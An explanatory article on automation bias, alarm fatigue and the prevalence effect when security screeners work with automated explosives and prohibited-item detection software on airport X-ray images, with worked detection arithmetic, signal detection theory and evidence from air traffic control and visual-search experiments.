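# Automation bias and alarm fatigue in AI-assisted baggage screening

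## How bag screening works and how automated alarms change the screener's task

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. Alarm fatigue is a weaker or slower response to alarms after frequent exposure to them. Psychologists have studied both problems in aviation and medicine, and both are now practical concerns at airport security checkpoints, where software marks suspicious areas in X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners, the security officers who judge those images, once searched every image without automated help. At many airports they now also judge the software's alarms, and under the newest arrangement they see only the images that triggered an alarm.

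### One bag, from the belt to release

A cabin bag passes through the X-ray machine on a belt, and its image appears on the screener's monitor. The screener searches the image for a target, meaning any prohibited item, such as a gun, knife or bomb, and decides within seconds whether the bag is harmless. A harmless bag goes back to its owner. Any other bag goes to secondary search, where staff test it for traces of explosive, open it, or do both. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires a screener who cannot tell whether a bag contains a prohibited item to reject it or screen it again until satisfied.

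*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) divides the screener's work in those few seconds into a visual search and a decision. A screener can therefore miss a target by never looking at it or by looking at it and judging it harmless. In one of the paper's experiments, 31 working screeners judged images both normally and when told to report targets more readily. Eye tracking indicated that the instruction changed their decisions but had little effect on search errors. An automated alarm could affect either task, since a frame on the screen draws the eye to a place and also suggests that it contains a threat.

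Real threats are extremely rare and airports add artificial ones, so almost every threat a screener sees at work is a test. Threat image projection (TIP) software inserts stored images of threats into images of real bags during work, to test screeners and give them feedback. Authorities also send testers through the checkpoint with simulated weapons and explosives. According to *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022), these measures together raise prevalence, the share of images that contain a threat, real or artificial, to about 2–4%. For simulated explosives alone, *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from CASRA, a Zurich research centre that Schwaninger chairs, estimates the share at about 1–2%.

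EU law also limits how long a screener may review images without a break. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), a person screening cabin baggage should normally spend no more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images, and must then review none for at least 10 minutes. The limit applies only while the flow of images is uninterrupted, which suits a checkpoint where every bag produces an image. It is less clear when the limit would apply if software withholds most images from the screener, and the latest amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), does not clarify this.

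### What the machines detect

Many checkpoints use multi-view X-ray machines, which typically show the screener two flat pictures of the same bag, taken from directions about 90° apart. Objects overlap in any flat picture, and the second view helps to separate them. Computed tomography scanners take X-ray measurements from many directions around the bag, and a computer assembles them into a three-dimensional image that the screener can rotate.

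Two kinds of software analyse these images. One, an explosives detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB), looks for explosive or chemical material but not for guns or knives. Explosive material has no fixed shape, so a screener's trained ability to recognise shapes is of limited use in finding it. EU law requires the system to raise an alarm when a bag contains specified quantities of explosive or chemical material, whatever its shape, position or orientation, and when an item in the bag prevents the system from making that check. An EDSCB alarm may therefore indicate either a suspicious substance or an area the system could not assess.

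An automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS) uses algorithms to recognise objects. Smiths Detection's *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, a manufacturer's account, lists firearms, knives, scissors, axes, grenades, ammunition and blunt objects among those it can identify. EU law sets three standards for this software, with standard 1 the least demanding in detection. Certification is recent. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), under which national laboratories test security equipment, publishes a list of approved systems. The 28 July edition (ECAC, 2026) has two entries, from the software firm SeeTrue and from Smiths Detection. Both run on tomography scanners and meet standard 1.

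An alarm appears on the screen as a coloured frame, usually red, around the suspicious area. If the screen shows two views of the bag, the frame appears in both.

Airports bought explosives detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB) to save time as well as to catch more explosives. European rules let passengers leave laptops and other electronics in their bags when a sufficiently advanced system is in use, which saves time at the trays and reduces the number of images per passenger. But the electronics make each image more crowded, so the part of the search that the system doesn't help with becomes harder. Huegli and colleagues designed their experiment around this trade-off.

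### Four ways to divide the work

The same machine can leave the screener with very different jobs, depending on the operating rule around it.

| Arrangement | Images the screener sees | Who decides about an alarm | What the screener stops doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided search | All | There are no alarms | Nothing |
| On-screen alarm resolution | All, with alarms framed | The screener, from the image | Nothing; judging alarms is added to the search |
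| Automated decision | All | The machine: the bag goes to secondary search | Clearing bags that raised an alarm |
| Image on alarm only | Only those with an alarm | The screener | Searching images without an alarm |

With on-screen alarm resolution, screeners are still formally required to search the whole image, inside and outside the frames. They may clear an item the machine flagged or flag one it did not. One of the main questions for the experiments is whether screeners actually keep searching outside the frames.

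Under automated decision, the screener can no longer dismiss an alarm but still searches the X-ray image for threats. CASRA stresses that screeners must keep looking for bombs as well as guns and knives, because EDSCB misses some bombs that a person can find. According to the same newsletter, most countries had chosen automated decision for EDSCB by 2021. Some used on-screen resolution instead to limit the number of bags sent to secondary search, since searching a fifth of all bags by hand would be impractical.

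Image on alarm only removes far more of the screener's task, because screeners search only the images on which the software raises an alarm. In Europe, the 2023 regulation allows this at checkpoints that use explosives detection equipment, where each image must be "viewed by the screener or analysed by" APIDS software. The screener must still view every image if the checkpoint uses plain X-ray equipment. The first approvals followed three years later. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reports that the approval of April 2026 covers "alarm‑only screening workflows". An airport can also use APIDS as an aid and leave the final decisions to staff, as Frankfurt does according to Airport Industry-News' *Fraport deploys AI item detection systems at Frankfurt Airport*.

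The regulation treats the two kinds of alarm differently, so a new European lane can combine two rows of the table. An explosives alarm must lead to a second screening method, whatever the screener thinks of it. An APIDS alarm, which signals a possible knife or gun, must be resolved to the screener's satisfaction. An older rule still applies where an airport installed its explosives detection system before 1 July 2023 and uses it without APIDS. There, the screener may resolve explosives alarms from the image and must send the bag for further screening only when an article's identity is unclear.

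### A thousand bags

Take 1,000 bags, of which 20 contain a simulated explosive and 980 are harmless. An EDSCB raises an alarm on 16 of the 20 and on 98 of the 980. Each bag then falls under one of four outcomes:

- The 16 targets with an alarm are hits.
- The 4 targets without one are misses.
- The 98 harmless bags with an alarm are false alarms.
- The 882 harmless bags without one are correct rejections.

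The machine's hit rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and its false alarm rate is 98 out of 980, or 10%. Because the false alarm rate applies to 980 bags and the hit rate to only 20, 98 of the 114 alarms are false and only about one in seven is true.

Both rates lie within the ranges that Huegli and colleagues give for advanced multi-view EDSCB, of 75–90% for hits and 6–20% for false alarms. Those ranges come from publications of 2015 and 2018, so they describe equipment from about a decade ago. The highest hit rate should not be assumed to occur with the lowest false alarm rate, because a manufacturer can make a system alarm more readily, which increases both. CASRA put the false alarm rate at about 20% for machines of this class that reached hit rates of 80–90%.

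Fewer figures are available for newer systems. In the same 2021 newsletter, CASRA reported that some multi-view systems with updated algorithms had hit rates above 80% with false alarm rates below 10%. For tomography, it said only that false alarm rates were possibly below 5%, "at least in the near future", citing airports and manufacturers, and it gave no hit rate. ECAC's certification list shows which standard a system met but not its detection rates, and the detailed requirements are in a Commission decision that is not public. If the 5% figure is right, an experiment that simulates a false alarm rate of 20% exaggerates how often a screener using a new scanner sees a false alarm.

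Now add a screener who resolves the alarms on screen. The screener's figures below are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Bags | Screener reports a target | Screener clears the bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, alarm | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Target, no alarm | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Harmless, alarm | 10 | 88 | 98 |
| Harmless, no alarm | 18 | 864 | 882 |

Compliance is the share of machine alarms on which the screener also reports a target. In this example it is 22 out of 114, or 19%. Reliance is the share of images without an alarm that the screener also clears, which here is 867 out of 886, or 98%. Neither rate measures how well the screener performs. A perfect screener, who reported all 20 targets and nothing else, would comply with 14% of these alarms, since only 16 of the 114 are true. A compliance of 19% could come from excellent judgement or from dismissing most alarms at random.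 Looking at true and false alarms separately distinguishes the two. In this example, the screener accepted 75% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones.

The table contains three kinds of error that involve the machine. An omission error is a target missed because the machine gave no alarm, and the 3 cleared bags in the second row may be examples. A commission error is accepting a false alarm, as happened with the 10 harmless bags in the third row. The 18 in the last row are the screener's own false alarms. The third kind of error is dismissing a true alarm, as happened with the 4 cleared bags in the first row. When this happens because earlier false alarms have led the screener to ignore the machine, researchers call it a cry-wolf effect.

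These definitions depend on why the screener made the error. A screener may miss a target in a bag that raised no alarm because the lack of an alarm was reassuring, or because the target was so hard to see that nobody would have found it. Counting misses doesn't distinguish between these causes, so an experiment needs a comparison group that judges the same images without the machine. The same applies to dismissed alarms, because even a screener who has met very few false alarms will dismiss some true ones by misreading the image.

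Together, the screener and machine report 13 of the 20 targets, a hit rate of 65%, compared with 80% for the machine alone. The false alarm rate also falls, from 10% to about 3%, so staff search 41 bags instead of 114. An early test at San Francisco's airport, reported by the National Academies, showed a similar trade-off. An operator resolved the alarms of the CTX-5000 SP, an early tomography scanner for baggage. False alarms fell from 150 to 5 and detection fell by about an eighth, from 102 to 89, on scales whose reference values were not disclosed. The sample was small, at 131, and in the first round of tests the operator took an average of 50 seconds to resolve an alarm, far longer than the few seconds taken at a cabin checkpoint.

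A count of bags hides one further error, the miscue, in which an alarm marks a harmless area while a target lies elsewhere in the same image. Suppose that in one of the 16 "hits" the frame surrounds a harmless item and the explosive is in another part of the bag. The count treats this alarm as correct, but a screener who resolves it on screen may examine the framed area, correctly find it harmless, and clear the bag. Miscues can also involve different types of threat. An EDSCB does not detect weapons, so a harmless item may set off the explosives alarm while a knife elsewhere in the bag goes unmarked.

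The consequences of these errors depend on the operating rule. Under automated decision, all 114 bags with an alarm go to secondary search, so the screener can no longer dismiss the 4 true alarms missed above, and staff at least open the bag after a miscue. If the screener treats the other 886 images as before, the checkpoint stops 17 of the 20 targets for secondary search instead of 13, but staff must search 133 bags, more than three times as many.

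With image on alarm only, the screener sees 114 images instead of 1,000, and 14% of them contain a target instead of 2%. This may well help detection, since screeners miss more targets when targets are rare. But reliance is now 100% by rule, because the screener never sees a bag that the machine has cleared. All four targets that the machine misses go through, including the one that the screener previously found without its help. If the screener judges the alarms as before, the checkpoint stops 12 of the 20 targets.

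## What theory predicts when threats are rare and alarms are frequent

In the thousand-bag example, the machine caught 80% of the targets (its hit rate), but only 16 of its 114 alarms, or 14%, were true. The probability that an alarm is true is called the positive predictive value (PPV). Theories of how people respond to alarms usually start from the PPV because screeners see the alarms and sometimes learn whether one was true, but they don't directly experience the hit rate.

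### Why an accurate machine gives mostly false alarms

Call the machine's hit rate h, its false alarm rate f and the prevalence p. Out of N bags, pN contain a target, and the machine raises an alarm on hpN of those. The other (1 − p)N bags are harmless, and it raises an alarm on f(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms removes N:

PPV = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

CASRA ran an experiment with a simulated EDSCB that had a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, close to the multi-view machines then in use. At a prevalence of 9%, the formula gives 0.077 / (0.077 + 0.182), or about 0.30, which agrees with the PPV that CASRA reports. At 1.5%, the middle of CASRA's estimate for simulated explosives at real checkpoints, it gives 0.013 / (0.013 + 0.197), or about 0.06. An alarm from the same machine is therefore about five times as likely to be true in an experiment at 9%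 prevalence as at a checkpoint at 1.5%.

Suppose an engineer cuts the false alarm rate to 5% and keeps the hit rate at 86%. The PPV rises to 0.63 at 9% prevalence, but only to 0.21 at 1.5%. At the lower prevalence this machine classifies 95% of all bags correctly, and nearly four in five of its alarms are still false. As in the thousand-bag example, the cause is the sheer number of harmless bags, here about 66 for each one with a target. For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.3%. (Accuracy is a poor measure here anyway. A machine that never raised an alarm would be right about 98.5% of the bags.)

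These figures count tests as targets. If one bag in ten million contained a real bomb, a number chosen only for illustration, a machine that detected 86% of bombs and falsely flagged 20% of harmless bags would raise about 2.3 million alarms for each bomb it detected.

### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

A machine can have a low PPV and still be good at telling explosives from harmless things. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates that ability from the tendency to report a target. In the version that Sterchi and colleagues describe, each image gives the observer, whether a person or a machine, some evidence that a target is present. Target images usually give more evidence than harmless ones, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The observer reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the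 criterion. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. For rates of 86% and 20%, the result is 1.08 − (−0.84), or about 1.9.

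In the same experiment, CASRA simulated two other machines, one with a stricter threshold and one used in a risk-based scheme where the EDSCB is active for only a quarter of the bags. The last row of the table shows the hypothetical improved machine described above.

| Machine | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | PPV at 9% prevalence | PPV at 1.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
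| Low false alarm rate | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Risk-based | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Improved (hypothetical) | 86% | 5% | 2.7 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

The state-of-the-art machine and the one with few false alarms are equally sensitive and differ only in threshold, but an alarm from the second is roughly twice as likely to be correct. The risk-based scheme misses about four targets in five, but its alarms are as likely to be correct as those of the state-of-the-art machine. A screener who judged the equipment by how often its alarms were correct would therefore rank it wrongly.

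The simple d′ formula has a flaw when researchers apply it to screeners. It assumes that evidence varies equally among target images and harmless ones. Targets differ greatly in difficulty, which probably spreads their distribution out. Sterchi and colleagues recommend that researchers also calculate an adjusted measure:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s·z(false alarm rate)]

The term s is the spread of the harmless distribution divided by the spread of the target distribution. Confidence ratings from 124 security officers gave an estimate of 0.5, and earlier studies put it near 0.6. In an invented example, a screener reports 60% of targets and 5% of harmless bags, then becomes readier to report and flags 71% and 15%. With s at 0.5, d_a stays at about 1.36, while d′ falls from 1.90 to 1.59. Alarms can change a screener's readiness to report in this way, so researchers who measured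 only d′ might conclude that an alarm system had impaired detection when it had only made screeners more willing to send bags for search.

### How an ideal screener would use an alarm

An ideal screener would ignore neither the machine nor the image. They would begin with the prevalence and adjust it for both. The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability that the bag contains a target divided by the probability that it does not:

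odds of a target = p / (1 − p) × machine ratio × image ratio

The machine ratio measures how much the machine's output should change the screener's mind. For an alarm it is h/f, because an alarm occurs with probability h when there is a target and f when there is none. Without an alarm it is (1 − h)/(1 − f). The image ratio is likewise the probability of such an image if the bag contains a target, divided by its probability if the bag is harmless.

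With a hit rate of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, an alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by 4.3 and the absence of an alarm multiplies them by 0.175. At 1.5% prevalence, the odds start at about 1 to 66. An alarm raises them to about 1 to 15, and no alarm lowers them to about 1 to 375. Before looking at the image, the ideal screener therefore puts the odds of a threat about 25 times as high for a bag with an alarm as for one without, though even the bag with the alarm is probably harmless.

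Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the machine's and the screener's errors are independent both among bags that contain a target and among bags that don't. If both tend to miss the same bombs, a clean-looking image adds less reassurance than the formula implies when the machine gives no alarm. EDSCB responds to material, while screeners rely largely on shapes and components, so their errors should differ at least partly.

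How suspicious must a bag be before it is worth searching? That depends on what each mistake costs. Let M be the cost of missing a target and S the cost of a needless search, and assume that a search always finds what is there. If P is the probability of a target, searching avoids an expected loss of P × M and wastes an expected (1 − P) × S. It is therefore worthwhile when

P > S / (S + M)

If a miss and a needless search are equally bad, the screener should search only when a target is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad, a probability of 1% is enough. An alarm with a PPV of 0.06 justifies a search, before anyone studies the image, as long as a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a needless search. Even the hypothetical rate of one real bomb in ten million bags need not change this conclusion. At five euros a search, checking 2.3 million alarms would cost about 12 million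 euros, far less than the price of an airliner.

An ideal screener would still sometimes overrule the machine because of what the image shows. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless search. The screener should then dismiss an alarm only if the image is at least six or seven times as likely to come from a harmless bag as from one with a target. When there is no alarm, they should report a target only if the image is almost four times as likely to come from a bag with a target as from a harmless one. The two thresholds differ only because the machine's output differs, since the prevalence of targets and the relative harm of the two errors are the same in both cases.

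For a built-up bomb, with a battery, detonator and wires, the image often provides evidence that strong. But according to CASRA, bare explosive often looks like a harmless organic mass even to well-trained screeners, so its image ratio stays close to 1 and the screener has little basis for overruling the machine. An ideal screener would then follow the alarm almost every time, provided the harm from a miss justified a search at all. The theory gives no reason to accept some of these alarms and dismiss others that look the same.

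### Matching the odds

In guessing games where one outcome occurs 70% of the time, many players predict it on about 70% of rounds, although predicting it every time would win more often. Psychologists call this probability matching. A screener who matched probabilities would accept about the same share of alarms as were true.

Suppose 100 alarms have a PPV of 0.30 and the images don't help the screener tell which alarms are correct. Accepting all of them leads to 70 needless searches. A screener who matches the PPV by accepting 30% at random catches, on average, 9 of the 30 targets, misses 21 and orders 21 needless searches. If one miss is as bad as 100 needless searches, matching does as much harm as 2,121 needless searches, compared with 70 for accepting everything. Random matching is never the best policy when the images are uninformative, because it is better to search on every alarm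 if the PPV exceeds the break-even probability and on none if it doesn't.

CASRA found that working screeners' overall compliance was close to the PPV. Both matching and perfect screening would produce this result, as in the thousand-bag example, so the overall rate cannot distinguish between them. CASRA's screeners accepted true alarms more often than false ones, which rules out purely random acceptance but not behavior between random acceptance and perfect screening. With a PPV of 0.30, for instance, a screener who accepted half the true alarms and about a fifth of the false ones would also comply about 30% of the time.

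CASRA recommends instructing screeners to send every bag with an alarm to secondary search where the PPV is below 0.5. Weighing misses against needless searches would produce that threshold only if the two were equally harmful, and a miss is worse. The threshold makes more sense as a prediction about behaviour, because people who match probabilities will dismiss most alarms when the PPV is below 0.5 if the decision is left to them.

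### What the screener adds to the machine, and takes away

Under on-screen alarm resolution, the share of targets that the screener and machine catch together is

joint hit rate = h·c + (1 − h)(1 − r)

The first term covers targets that raised an alarm. The machine marks a share h of all targets, and the screener accepts a share c of those true alarms. The second term covers the targets that the machine missed, a share 1 − h. The screener clears a share r of these and finds the rest, 1 − r. In the thousand-bag example, h was 0.80, and c and r were both 0.75. The total is therefore 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65, which matches the 65% obtained by counting.

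(Both c and r are narrower than the overall compliance and reliance rates, which include harmless bags. A screener can have a reliance of 98% and still find most of the machine's misses, or none of them.)

The screener and machine together find more targets than the machine alone only if the screener's finds among unmarked targets, (1 − h)(1 − r), exceed the true alarms the screener dismisses, h(1 − c). With a machine hit rate of 86%, a screener who found every target the machine missed would add 14 percentage points, but dismissing about 16% of the true alarms would cancel that gain. If the screener finds only half of the machine's misses, dismissing about 8% would cancel the gain. The share of true alarms the screener can dismiss without a net loss shrinks as machines improve, because a better machine leaves fewer targets for the screener to find and marks more that the screener might dismiss.

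A screener working with a machine can also find more targets than the screener alone but fewer than the machine alone. For example, a screener might find half of some difficult class of target unaided, while the machine marks 86%. With the machine's help, the screener accepts 65% of the true alarms but finds only 20% of the unmarked targets, having come to trust the machine when it gives no alarm. The joint hit rate is 0.56 + 0.03, or 59%. Automation has raised the hit rate by nine points over unaided search, but it has also made the screener worse at finding unmarked targets. Whether such an experiment counts as a success depends on whether its designers compare the joint result with the unaided screener or with the machine alone.

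Operating rules fix either c or r. Automated decision sets c to 1, so the joint hit rate becomes h + (1 − h)(1 − r), which is at least the machine's own hit rate if the search finds the target. Image on alarm only sets r to 1, so the joint hit rate becomes h·c and cannot exceed h, however skilled the screener. The choice between the two rules also depends on how many harmless bags staff must search, which this formula leaves out.

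### Why people discount alarms

The best-known explanation for dismissed alarms is loss of credibility. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) examined how false alarms weaken the response to later warnings. The book has chapters on the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, and attempts to restore credibility by explaining what caused the false alarms. Baggage-screening researchers, including Huegli and colleagues, have borrowed the idea of a cry-wolf effect.

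*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance from reliance, which discussions of credibility tend to merge. Compliance, or acting on an alarm, should depend on the PPV. Reliance, or treating a bag as safe when there is no alarm, should depend on the negative predictive value, the probability that such a bag is harmless. At 1.5% prevalence, with a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, that probability is 99.7%, and cutting the false alarm rate to 5% barely changes it. A rational screener who met fewer false alarms would therefore comply more but treat bags without an alarm much as before.

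Actual behaviour follows this pattern only in part. Meyer's earlier *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) found that people made less than optimal use of a warning system whether or not its warnings were valid. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) tested the separation between compliance and reliance more directly. Compliance was stable and did not vary with the negative predictive value, as expected of a rational user. However, reliance also varied with the PPV, which should have almost no effect on it. The paper concludes that compliance and reliance are separate but related forms of trust. If that holds for screeners, a software update that reduces false alarms could change how carefully they search bags that trigger no alarm.

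A screener who discounts weak alarms for good reasons is still processing them, so this is not yet alarm fatigue. Their response should recover when the PPV improves or a miss becomes more serious, and they should respond at once to a clear image of a bomb. Alarm fatigue should grow with the number of alarms even if the share of true ones stays constant, and it should affect responses to obvious threats as well as doubtful ones, because the screener has become slower to look. An airport could address a reasoned discount by telling screeners how likely an alarm is to be true and how serious a miss would be, whereas fatigue would call for fewer alarms or shorter periods of screening.

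Discounting alerts can even be a good way to manage attention. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots performed a tracking task that stood in for flying while an alert helped them monitor for traffic conflicts. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less and their tracking improved, apparently because they spent less time on poor information and had more for tracking. A screener who spends less time on each frame may likewise have more time to search the rest of the bag, where a knife the system missed would be.

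CASRA's experiment allows a rough test of whether screeners discount alarms according to their positive predictive value (PPV) or become fatigued by the number of alarms. The state-of-the-art and risk-based machines had the same PPV, but at 9% prevalence the state-of-the-art machine raises an alarm on about 26 images in 100 and the risk-based machine on about 6. If the number of alarms caused fatigue, compliance should have been much lower with the state-of-the-art machine. It was nearly the same with both, which favours the PPV explanation. The comparison cannot exclude fatigue at a checkpoint, because an experimental session is much shorter than months of shifts.

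### Evidence from air traffic control

Frequent false alarms do not always weaken the response to true ones. Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when their equipment predicts that two aircraft will come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. They found that 47% of the alerts were false, but facilities with higher false alert rates did not have slower responses, more losses of required separation, or more true alerts after which no aircraft changed course or height. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

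This is good evidence against a general law because it comes from working professionals facing real conflicts and measures what happened to aircraft instead of what people said. But the comparison covers only five facilities, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

Other researchers who studied the same kind of equipment were more concerned. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of minimum-altitude warnings in en-route facilities were nuisances. They warned that such alerts distract controllers and can desensitise them. Their report of the previous year, *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (2007), recommended changes to the alert algorithms and to how the alerts appear. Both predate the article by Wickens, Rice and colleagues, so neither is a response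 to it. A count of nuisance alerts also cannot establish that controllers ignore true ones, particularly when the estimate draws on how often controllers responded.

In a more extreme case from West Africa, experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts that an upper-airspace system generated over 11 months and judged all but two to be false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), which reports the review, raises the possibility that frequent false alerts of this type could produce a cry-wolf effect, especially if they share a sound with other alarms, because controllers might then disregard the other alarms too.

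The stronger objection to applying the reassuring air traffic result to screening is that controllers and screeners are in different positions. More than half the alerts in the five American facilities were true, compared with perhaps one in sixteen for an older EDSCB in operation. A controller has usually been following both aircraft for some time and can judge an alert against what they already know, whereas a screener has a few seconds to judge a bag they have never seen. The controllers who acted before the alert were hardly depending on it. When a screener can see a bomb's components without help, the two situations are comparable, and theory would predict little cry-wolf effect there either. With bare explosive, the screener has almost no independent evidence, so the air traffic result is much less reassuring.

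### Complacency and the bags without an alarm

Credibility explains why screeners dismiss alarms, but not why they might search a bag less thoroughly when it triggers no alarm. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) offers an explanation based on attention. It reviews two phenomena that researchers had mostly studied separately. Complacency is poor monitoring of automation, and it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias occurs when people use imperfect decision aids, and it leads to both omission and commission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. The person either fails to look at the evidence or looks at it without properly taking it in.

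Baggage screening with an EDSCB fits the conditions for complacency fairly well. The machine looks for explosives while the screener alone must find guns and knives, so a manual task competes with an automated one in every image. A screener short of time could sensibly leave the explosives to the machine. According to the review, experts are as prone to complacency as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. The review also found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. This is compatible with CASRA's faith in clear instructions, because telling screeners to send every bag with an alarm to secondary search removes the need for judgement, whereas telling them to stay alert requires attention they may be unable to sustain.

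In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey also count omission errors as automation bias. The Wickens and Clegg experiment examined the first failure after people had repeatedly seen the automation work correctly. EDSCB users have that experience only with the bags the system doesn't flag, which almost never contain a threat, while they see false alarms throughout the day.

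Explanations based on attention and on statistics can predict the same errors. A screener who examines a bag the machine did not flag and judges the evidence too weak, given odds of 1 to 375, may have made a reasonable decision that was wrong. A screener who never looked at the target because the machine raised no alarm has shown automation bias. Eye tracking can help distinguish the two cases, although a person can look directly at an object without noticing it.

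### Ignoring alarms and trusting silence

The same screener can distrust a machine's alarms and trust its silence too much. If 1.5% of bags contain a target, a machine with a hit rate of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 20% raises about 210 alarms per 1,000 bags, of which 197 are false. It stays silent on the other 790 or so, and only about two of those contain a target. The screener therefore correctly learns from experience that alarms are usually wrong and silence is nearly always right.

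Dismissing a correct alarm and overlooking a threat the machine missed both end with the screener clearing the bag. A single expectation that bags are harmless, which is correct 98.5% of the time before the machine gives a result, will produce both errors. In the joint hit rate formula, this expectation lowers c and raises r, so both terms shrink.

When the machine raises no alarm, it is correct for 99.7% of bags, but mostly because targets are rare. If it never raised an alarm, it would still be correct for 98.5% of bags. Screeners have no easy way to notice this. Staff who open a bag after a false alarm discover the mistake within minutes, but when machine and screener both miss a target, the bag goes back to its owner. Unless the target was a test, probably nobody at the checkpoint ever learns of the miss.

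Huegli and colleagues argue that people who can evaluate the machine's advice for themselves will confirm its true alarms and notice its misses, while those who cannot must rely on what usually happens. They cite a simulated military task in which operators noticed the automation's errors more readily when the images were of good quality. If this is right, screeners viewing a crowded bag, which is harder to judge, should comply less with true alarms and rely more on the absence of an alarm.

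Better detection systems won't necessarily solve both alarm fatigue and automation bias. Fewer false alarms raise the positive predictive value (PPV), which gives screeners more reason to comply with alarms. A higher hit rate leaves fewer targets unmarked, but Huegli and colleagues point out that omission errors occur mainly with systems that have high hit rates, because their misses are so rare that screeners don't notice them.

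## Experiments on vigilance and rare targets

Low prevalence makes most alarms false and also changes how people search, even without a machine's help. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

### Missing what rarely appears

The best-known demonstration that people miss rare targets more often is a 2005 laboratory experiment. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports a later experiment that built on it. In the 2005 experiment, volunteers looked for tools among semi-transparent objects on a noisy background, a rough imitation of an X-rayed bag. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They almost never raised false alarms (0.03%), although the experimenters had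 offered incentives that should have encouraged them. In a 2007 follow-up with realistic X-ray images of bags, the miss rate was 20% when half the bags contained a target and 46% when 2% did.

Wolfe and colleagues tested whether training protects people from missing rare targets by showing five blocks of bag images to 125 newly trained American screeners. At low prevalence, no more than 5% of the bags contained a target and the screeners got no feedback. At high prevalence, half the bags contained a target and the screeners got feedback. These screeners too missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, and their answers were consistent with a stricter threshold for reporting one. Because prevalence and feedback changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

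Hurry could also explain the misses, since people who clear one bag after another get faster and may stop looking too soon. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the abstract of an experiment that tested this idea by putting targets in 98% of simulated bags. People raised more false alarms, so their threshold for reporting a target was looser than when targets are rare, but they gave their frequent "target" answers no faster. A habit of quick, repeated answers therefore cannot fully explain the misses. Slowing people down doesn't cure the effect either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including enforced slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and they also raised false alarms, as a looser threshold would.

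In some laboratory misses, a person presses the "no target" key out of habit and notices the target a moment too late. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people who could correct their responses missed few rare targets. Rich, Kunar and colleagues, in *Exploring the boundaries of the low prevalence effect*, found different prevalence effects in a slow, difficult search and a highly efficient one. Slips probably explain more of the misses in the efficient search, where people need little time to see the target. A screener can often call a bag back, so the laboratory figures may overstate how often screeners miss a plainly visible gun. The chance to call a bag back matters less for explosives, which a screener may not recognise at all.

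The prevalence of targets at a checkpoint is not obvious either. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* that screeners also look for prohibited items that are not weapons, such as liquids, and find them more often than most experiments would suggest. This would weaken the prevalence effect if finding a water bottle kept screeners ready to find a bomb.

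In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a computer game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, and players risk nothing by missing one. But if Mitroff is right that searchers adjust to the frequency of each type of target, seeing knives regularly would do little to help checkpoint screeners detect bombs.

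### Failing to look and failing to recognise

Eye tracking shows whether a screener missed a target because they never looked at it or because they looked at it and judged it harmless. Researchers identify failures to look by measuring whether and how soon the screener's eyes reach the target, and how many harmless objects the screener looks at first. They identify failures to recognise by measuring how long the screener takes to identify a target after looking at it, and how often the screener reports it.

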